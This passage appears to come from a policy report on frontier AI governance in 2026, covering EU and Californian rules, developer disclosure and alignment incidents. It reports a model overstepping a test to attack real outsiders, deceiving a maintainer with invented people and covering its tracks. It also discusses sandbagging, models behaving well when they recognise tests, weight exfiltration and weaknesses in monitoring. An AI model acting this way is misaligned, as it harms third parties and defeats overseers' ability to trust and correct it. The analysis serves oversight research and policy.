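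The Trump administration is also challenging state laws without waiting for Congress. KPMG (2026) lists Executive Order 14365 among the possible grounds for a challenge, and Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the department would have to persuade a court that federal law or the Constitution already overrides it. Newsweek reports that nobody has formally introduced the draft. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and California's legislators return to their bills the next day.

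## The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a single law for all member states. It puts duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread through products built on them. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the threshold as 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's. Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, would have crossed it before starting any reinforcement learning.

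Article 55 of the AI Act, as published by activeMind.legal, requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their hardware secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how many days a company has to report an incident, but a voluntary code of practice supplies those details.

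### Voluntary code, compulsory duties

Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. The Commission promises in its *General FAQ* that officials will then concentrate on whether the company follows the code.

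A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties as one that signs. It must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, what it does instead and why that satisfies the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with the code's, so in practice the code is the standard for non-signers too. The Commission also warns that non-signers may receive more requests for information and access to their models.

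The code's opening pages state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and a signatory can withdraw at any time.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright another way. The company said in 2025 that the copyright rules overreached and that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation.

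Meta has not signed the code, and neither have the leading Chinese developers. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. It does go beyond the Act in length, since the Act states four duties in a few lines and the code's safety chapter takes 40 pages to explain them. But refusing to sign probably leaves Meta with more legal uncertainty, because it must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

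### From the framework to the decision to proceed

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) starts with a safety framework, as SB 53 does. If Larkfield signs the code, it must notify the Commission that it is developing a model with systemic risk, and finalise its framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. In the framework, Larkfield must specify when in development it will run quick tests, who in the company is responsible for each risk, and when it expects to build a model more dangerous than any it has now. At least once a year, Larkfield must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether its staff have followed it.

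Larkfield then identifies the risks. The code requires it to consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Larkfield must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights or public health, and write scenarios describing how each risk could lead to harm.

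Next it estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. The main evidence comes from model evaluations, which must be rigorous enough for others to reproduce. Testers must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities, and they need access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

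Larkfield must now decide whether the risks are acceptable. For each compulsory risk, it sets measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a low tier might be the ability to find known flaws in a small firm's network, and a higher one the ability to break into a well-defended network without help. Larkfield must also leave a safety margin, because tests can understate what a model can do and safeguards can fail. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, Larkfield has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going on. This requirement applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it, so the chapter is a form of conditional limit.

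Larkfield still chooses the tiers, though, and judges its own results. The chapter constrains that choice by repeatedly requiring the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond the best practice that providers already accept. SB 53 has no comparable standard. But such a standard is limited by what the field knows how to do. If nobody has a good test for some danger, a company can meet the standard with a poor one.

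### The Model Report and outside evaluators

Larkfield must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. This is close to the safety case that Carlsmith wants from AI companies, except that Larkfield can release the model without waiting for approval. Larkfield may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies the justification at once.

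The report must contain enough information for officials to form their own view. Larkfield has to include all relevant evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, with more on request. It must also describe how it uses the model to develop or oversee other models, and how it expects to improve the model over the next six months. It generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models on the market.

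A company has to send a report only when it releases a model, so it can keep a model in-house for a long time without reporting on it. Larkfield would still have to test such a model during development, and the AI Office could ask for the results, but officials would need to know what to ask for. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments are better in this respect, despite their own weaknesses.

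Outside evaluators who do not depend on Larkfield financially must also test the model before release. Under one of two exceptions, Larkfield can skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or that was on the market before the code appeared. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and must have no known feature that materially raises the risk. This exemption is sensible for minor releases, and a company could not honestly use it for a new model that outperforms all the old ones.

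The other exception is easier to abuse. Larkfield may rely on its own tests if it searches early for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of an adequate search. Larkfield would have to explain the failure in the Model Report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Because there are few qualified evaluators and many companies want them, Larkfield could fail to appoint one even after searching in good faith.

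After release, Larkfield must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

### Incident deadlines

The chapter sets a deadline for the first report of a serious incident according to the type of harm:

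- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of the company;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The reporting period begins when the company learns of its model's involvement or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of the resolution, it must submit a final report that analyses the root cause.

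The attack on Hugging Face, which California did not count as reportable, seems to fit the five-day category. The chapter covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which appears to include models still in testing, though a company might dispute this or argue that the breach was not serious enough. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. If so, the reporting system did not work as intended. That alone does not prove that OpenAI breached its reporting duty, because it may have published the post within five days of discovering what its models had done.

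Larkfield's falsified logs, the other example from the previous section, would probably not be a serious incident in Europe, because they harmed nobody. The chapter instead treats them as a near miss, an event that could have become a serious incident, and a near miss can oblige the company to revise its Model Report. The European test is whether the event undermines the company's argument that the model is safe. This is easier to judge than California's test, which is whether the event demonstrates increased catastrophic risk, because the company has already written its argument down.

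### What the code asks about loss of control

Loss of control is the part of the chapter closest to alignment. It covers the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and its definition sets no minimum number of casualties. The risk could come from misalignment, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, or models that autonomously create or improve other models. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess this risk, even if its executives consider it far-fetched.

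Companies must also design their evaluations to minimise the chance of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do. The Model Report must set out the principles the company intends the model to follow. It should also mention changes that make safeguards harder to assess, such as the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, becoming harder for people to read. The security rules treat the model as a possible insider threat, so Larkfield must plan for the possibility that its model will try to steal its own weights or sabotage training.

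These requirements do not set a standard of alignment. A company must define its risk tiers by a model's capabilities, and may also include its propensities, meaning what the model tends to do. The company could therefore monitor closely whether its model can evade oversight, but measure only loosely whether it is inclined to. Once models are capable enough to evade control, safety depends on their propensities and on the safeguards around them, and capability tiers do not measure either. The emphasis on capabilities is understandable, because propensities are harder to measure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use.

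### The AI Office's powers

For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to companies about these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce them. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets it demand documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that may extend to the source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, *Article 93* allows officials to require safeguards. They can also require a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

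These powers go well beyond those in SB 53, but they still apply mainly to the European market. A company would lose its EU customers in a recall, but it could go on using the model in its American offices, and the article does not mention an order to stop training.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkfield's turnover is €2 billion, its maximum fine is €60 million, or about eleven days' revenue. The €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company of Larkfield's size, the European maximum is far above California's $1 million per violation, and large enough to make delaying a release seem inexpensive by comparison.

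The Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, and must first hear the company's response to the preliminary findings. The Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Detailed rules for evaluations and fine proceedings entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

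### What the AI Office has done so far

The office has moved cautiously. The European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. The lawyer Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers began. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

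When asked on 11 September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. This warning went further than the requests in August, which were questions, but neither was a finding that any company had broken the law.

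The office may not have enough people to go much further. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each company that received a request. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for AI safety staff across the whole office. The research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a secure channel for whistleblowers. Advisers and tips can help officials decide where to look, but the office still needs people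 to read the Model Reports and check the evaluations.

An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The rules now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products. Lawfare points out that the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

### Reports that the public does not see

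The main objection to the code is that companies give the most informative documents to a regulator and not to the public. They must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. SB 53 makes publication a standard requirement. The Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework because the framework was public. A European watchdog could not check a company's conduct against commitments that only the AI Office had seen.

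Defenders of confidentiality, including Winter and Bullock, reply that it permits fuller disclosure. They argue that no company would publish its security measures, its research plans for the next six months or samples of a model helping with a simulated attack, and that the public would not be safer if it did. The Model Report supports their argument, because it requires companies to disclose much more than California makes them publish.

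However, companies may withhold information even when it would be kept confidential. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that, in March 2026, an official said larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that the Act requires them to publish. Officials could not fine anyone then, but companies now risk a penalty for incomplete or misleading answers. The more lasting problem is that outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office is doing its job. Cornelißen notes that in September the Commission would not even comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU.

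Confidentiality makes sense for technical details but is much harder to justify for conclusions, such as whether a company filed on time, whether outsiders tested the model, and whether officials found the safety argument adequate. The AI Office could publish these conclusions without helping an attacker or a competitor. Until it does, the public depends on the company's own summary and on outside evaluators, whose right to publish is one of the chapter's best features.

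### Military and defence uses

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private contractor operates them. EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The exclusion covers autonomous weapons and software that helps officers choose targets, so the Act does not restrict these systems or require anyone to disclose how they work.

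The word "exclusively" matters for general-purpose models. If Larkfield sells the same model to hospitals and to a defence ministry, the model remains subject to Article 55 because it is on the civilian market. Targeting software that the ministry builds on the model falls outside the Act. A special version that Larkfield trains for the ministry and offers only to it would probably fall outside too, although the exclusion refers to systems and Article 55 to models. The code also lets companies redact their Model Reports where national security laws require it. An American developer with military customers might therefore have to withhold some information from the AI Office about a model that Europeans are using.

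## What developers disclose about alignment and what outsiders can check

Laws in Europe and three American states make developers describe how they manage severe risks, but companies still decide most of what the public learns about alignment. They could disclose the behaviour they want from their models, the training they use to get it, alignment test results, failures, internal deployment, and the access they give outside researchers.

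### What companies publish and what they keep

Companies are most open about the behaviour they want. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which explains how Claude models should act and why. OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October. Anyone can compare a model's behaviour with these documents. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, so it may not describe what the company wants from specialised ones.

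Companies tend to publish findings from their training work but not the materials behind them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that adding alignment exercises to reinforcement learning made a model less prone to biased reasoning, in which it interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. To repeat the experiment, an outsider would need the exercises, the scoring and the rest of the training mix. Even the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body with better access than most, lacked information about the training when it investigated a serious failure by an Anthropic model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) write in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that their evidence about the causes is indirect as a result.

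Test results appear mainly in system cards. The one for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, runs to 244 pages. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called the model its best-aligned to date and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because people give a more capable model harder and riskier tasks. System cards usually consist of scores, summaries and selected excerpts, so readers cannot check the scores against the transcripts.

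Companies disclosed several serious failures in 2026, but they chose where to look for them. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. While gathering material for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It now plans to report on alignment regularly, using criteria it will set itself.

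Outsiders know least about internal deployment, and they learn details about it when a company happens to mention them. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the think tank IST points to the useful detail that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting Mythos Preview work more widely as an agent inside the company.

Outside researchers get access only if developers consent. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute collaborates voluntarily with Anthropic and OpenAI and has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the four incidents is unusually generous. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks at first, and both sides must agree to extend it.

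### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 UK AISI ran seven models through a hacking exercise on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. It left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, reports that in ten of these runs a model took action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 of the 122 runs. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

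In the worst run, nobody had instructed Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, but it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute admitted that it had made this more likely. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible by legitimate means, although the model also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. The institute also had no monitoring designed to follow tests in real time. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour.

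### Two reports on the same conduct

The first accounts were cautious about the model. The institute wrote on 4 August that it could not be certain when Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's response, which emphasised the test and called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, said only that the company was analysing the incident in depth.

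Both organisations published full assessments on 23 October, 87 days after UK AISI detected the problem. The institute summarised its findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), alongside the longer study by Järviniemi and colleagues.

Mythos 5 had called real people "personas" in its reasoning, so the main question was whether it had mistaken them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident to investigate. An AI agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model resume its task while another program simulated the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack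 would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 insertions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this experiment also attacked in situations they called harmful when asked, though for some the result depended on how the researchers worded the question. These results suggest that asking a model how it will behave is not a reliable way to find out.

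Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) closely examines the worst run, then the other eight in which Mythos 5 overstepped, and reaches a harsh verdict. In *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Arghire (2026) describes the behaviour as severe overreach and dishonesty.

The institute tested more models, including OpenAI's. It built 100 simulated exercises and measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four, three of them newer Claude models, did so in 1 per cent or less.

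Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they differ on why its successors did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the explanation as either improved training or awareness of being tested. Anthropic had already suggested in September that it was training. The institute found that the newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, and concluded that it could not tell real improvement from good behaviour under observation. The institute's conclusion is the safer one until someone tests the newer models in conditions they do not recognise as a test.

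### What a third party could check

Readers can check much of the institute's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues print the altered summary with their changes marked. They also list 15 kinds of argument that the maintainer was simulated, all of which they judged clearly invalid. In one of these, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

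Outsiders cannot check the transcripts. A small number of researchers at the two organisations could read the full versions, and a larger group could read redacted ones. The institute chose the published excerpts for clarity. Another laboratory could build similar exercises, but to repeat the measurements it would need access to the models without their filters and with their complete chain of thought, which only the developers can grant.

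The institute had a reason to stress the model's failings because it ran the faulty test, while Anthropic, which made the model, had a reason to stress the test's flaws. But the institute published a list of its own mistakes and Anthropic condemned its own model, so their central findings are more credible than if each had blamed the other. However, they shared findings as they worked. The institute is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review, which will be the first by anyone who neither built the model nor ran the test.

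Anthropic did better on one of its own four incidents, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. It published the transcript for anyone to analyse. In July the company had described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept stating that it was in a simulation. It corrected itself in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's statements. With the transcript, outsiders could have raised that objection in July.

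### GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's safety cases

On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

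To judge that decision, an outsider would need to know which tests the model failed, by how much, and whether OpenAI's staff went on using it. A system card might answer some of these questions, but developers publish system cards when they release a model, and OpenAI didn't release this one. A company can therefore make a responsible decision and leave the public with very little evidence about the danger it avoided. Researchers elsewhere also lose the chance to check whether their own models have the same fault.

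The public has much better information about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. On the day of the Reuters report, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), based on tests it had run before the release. It found that the model attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The result is hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs in the later 100-exercise study that its tool results were fabricated. Because the finding is public, other researchers can at least debate it.

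In November, OpenAI described stricter procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now uses safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company also gave some details of its safeguards, including that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

A safety case can improve OpenAI's decisions even if no outsider reads it, because staff have to spell out their reasoning. It gives outsiders little assurance unless they, or an auditor they trust, can check the argument for weak steps. OpenAI reviews a model before its staff use it, which is earlier than the European Model Report and at a stage when outsiders usually know nothing about the model.

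### Fifteen questions about internal use

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that California and the European code both ask about internal use but do not specify what a company should report. Their proposal to fill that gap covers any model that does sensitive work inside a laboratory, such as writing training code or running safety tests, even if the public can use the model too. That is wiser than covering only secret models, because a public model can still damage its successor if the company uses it to write the successor's training data.

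The proposal has fifteen questions in four groups: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. To answer some of them, a company would report what share of its internal computation goes to these models, how long they typically work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the earlier sections, reports in March that its agents work alone for about an hour and that experts review 60 per cent of changes to its training code. In September it reports two days and 10 per cent. Neither report has to reveal a trade secret or anything illegal, but a regulator comparing them can see that human oversight is declining quickly and ask why.

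Charnock and colleagues recommend high-level summaries for the public and details for regulators or trusted outsiders. Companies could report benchmark scores after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Companies already disclose some similar information. For example, Anthropic has disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview.

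The proposal is a workshop paper based on earlier research and company documents, so it does not show how much work the questions would create or whether companies would answer candidly. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks they favour may soon be too easy to be informative. They also concede that a company's answers may be embarrassing and that confidentiality cannot fully remove this concern. A regulator would still need some way to check the answers, since a company that is losing control of its agents may not know how long they work unsupervised.

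### Commitments that change without notice

Outsiders who want to hold a company to its safety framework first have to notice when the company changes it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how hard that is. Zhu gathered 43 files containing the frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected one of six things, such as the scope of a commitment, the threshold that triggers it or how binding it is, and then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn about the change.

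The study measures silent changes in two ways. Under the strict measure, a change is silent unless the developer's account identifies it and its direction. Under the lenient measure, a partial mention is enough for a change not to count as silent, for example a statement that the company "updated" its evaluation commitments. If a company makes ten material changes, announces four, mentions three vaguely and omits three, its rate of silent changes is 60 per cent under the strict measure and 30 per cent under the lenient one.

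Across all the pairs, the strict rate was 64 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 69) and the lenient rate was 30 per cent. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. In nine cases a developer changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version label.

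Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, which are copies with every alteration marked, and it has done so for each recent revision of its main framework. It also has a separate compliance framework with a changelog covering four versions, but it has withdrawn the three earlier texts. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic says it changed in that framework, but they cannot compare the documents. xAI gave no account of its four revisions.

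These findings are uncertain. An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked others, but no second person coded the entries independently. The model's coding was consistent across repeated runs on which changes were material, but less consistent on whether a developer had announced them. The rate also depends on how finely one divides a framework into commitments. Counting weakenings does not show how important each one was, since a company may drop a promise because a better test has replaced it.

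Even by the lenient figure, readers who rely on companies' announcements seem to miss a lot. The justification California requires may explain a revision without listing every change. Zhu proposes requiring a list of the changes as well, which would take very little work because the company already has both versions.

### What a passed test can prove

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that even if a company published every alignment test it ran and its model passed them all, this would not establish what regulators most want to know. A model that hides an aim during testing produces the same results as a model that never had it.

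How much a passed test lowers the probability that a model has a hidden aim depends on how often a model with such an aim would pass. In a hypothetical group of models, one in ten has a hidden aim, and those without one always pass. If a model with a hidden aim recognises the test and passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the probability of a hidden aim only from 10 per cent to about 9. If it would pass only 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 2 per cent. The reported result is the same in both cases, and nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

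Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, codes and other instruments. Seventeen appeared after 2019 and came from at least thirteen jurisdictions, and the other four were included for comparison. For each instrument, they judged what access someone would need to verify its safety claims and what access independent evaluators routinely get, and they call the difference the audit gap. All seven instruments they examined most closely had one. Singapore's testing scheme came closest to having none, the European rules for the most capable models had a gap that better access might close, and California's SB 53 did worst.

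The rating for California depends on a generous reading of SB 53, which does not require developers to prove that a model has no hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can satisfy a law without anyone being able to verify the underlying claim, and that their ratings involve judgement. They assess evaluators' access using agreements from 2024 and 2025 and exclude one-off arrangements, so METR's current access to Anthropic might narrow the gap.

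Their argument applies to claims that something is absent. Behavioural tests can show that a fault is present, as the July incident did, and Seth and Sankarapu accept them for questions such as whether a model is biased or has a particular ability. UK AISI, describing its own work, calls tests for misalignment nascent. Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as that in its four incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

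Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model, for example with linear probes, which are simple statistical detectors that read a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. At those rates, if only one response in a thousand is deceptive, about ten in every eleven alarms will be false. Probes also need access to the model's internals, which evaluators seldom have. Seth and Sankarapu agree that these methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question. When Anthropic used such methods on its own incidents, it found only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements did not match its internal state.

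They therefore make the modest proposal that laws limit how much weight is given to behavioural tests and that developers add internal evidence to the access they already give evaluators. Supporters of a halt could go further and conclude that nobody should train more capable models until a test can show they are safe. That follows only if other safeguards, such as keeping a model off the internet and limiting what it can do, cannot make up for uncertainty about its aims.

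### How open alignment research should be

The case for near-total openness starts from the same difficulty. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, observes that most AI research aims to show what a system can do, while alignment research has to show what a system will not do, even when someone tries to make it misbehave. Such a claim deserves confidence only after capable people have tried hard to refute it, and they need the methods and data to do so.

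Navaie's pilot study suggests that alignment papers seldom report outside checks of their results. None of the ten papers in the study cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie coded the papers alone. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations seriously.

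Although a company loses sales when a rival copies its best product, it also has a practical reason to share its best method for preventing loss of control. A rival that uses the method is less likely to cause a catastrophe that would harm both companies. Outside scrutiny can also improve a company's work before outsiders find anything. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident because it was preparing transcripts for METR.

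The strongest objection to disclosure is that a detailed description of how a company monitors its models helps thieves and attackers. It might also help a misaligned model, since developers train models on public text. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give such details only to trusted outsiders. But secrecy can also hide weak defences. They cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could fix these without publishing the details.

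Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding information, though they matter for alignment because the training that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product. A company that reveals its alignment methods may therefore give away part of its commercial advantage. Disclosure could also make things less safe. If one company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to automated research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. Publishing later or giving a rounded figure would reduce that pressure.

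Misuse is a concern mainly with transcripts. An attacker can learn from a complete record of a capable model attacking real software, and the record may identify the victims. Redaction removes some of this risk, and Anthropic judged that it could safely publish one such transcript. Sharing a sealed copy of the more dangerous ones with several independent reviewers would preserve most of their scientific value.

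Contaminated tests are harder to deal with. Once a test is public, it can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recognise it and behave well only for that reason. The July replays show that recognition is a problem even with new tests. Evaluators therefore have to keep some tests secret, but then the public cannot judge their quality. An outside body could hold the secret tests, run them on every developer's models, and publish them when it replaces them.

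Navaie's proposed code also allows some information to be withheld. It has four levels of disclosure and a procedure for deciding what is too dangerous to release, which would be most useful if someone other than the developer made the decision. The objections justify withholding current tests, monitoring details and some transcripts from the public, at least for a time. They give a company no good reason to hide that a failure occurred, how often its model failed a test, or which safety commitments it has dropped.

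## Three dismissals at OpenAI and the protection of employees who speak to outsiders

Outside evaluators need people inside a company to tell them which records exist and which results look odd. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets employees share confidential information for that purpose. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff in the autumn of 2026, and contact with METR became part of the dispute over why.

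### What each side says

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Both also studied monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading its chain of thought. Jasmine Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases.

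The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI responded that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The company replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

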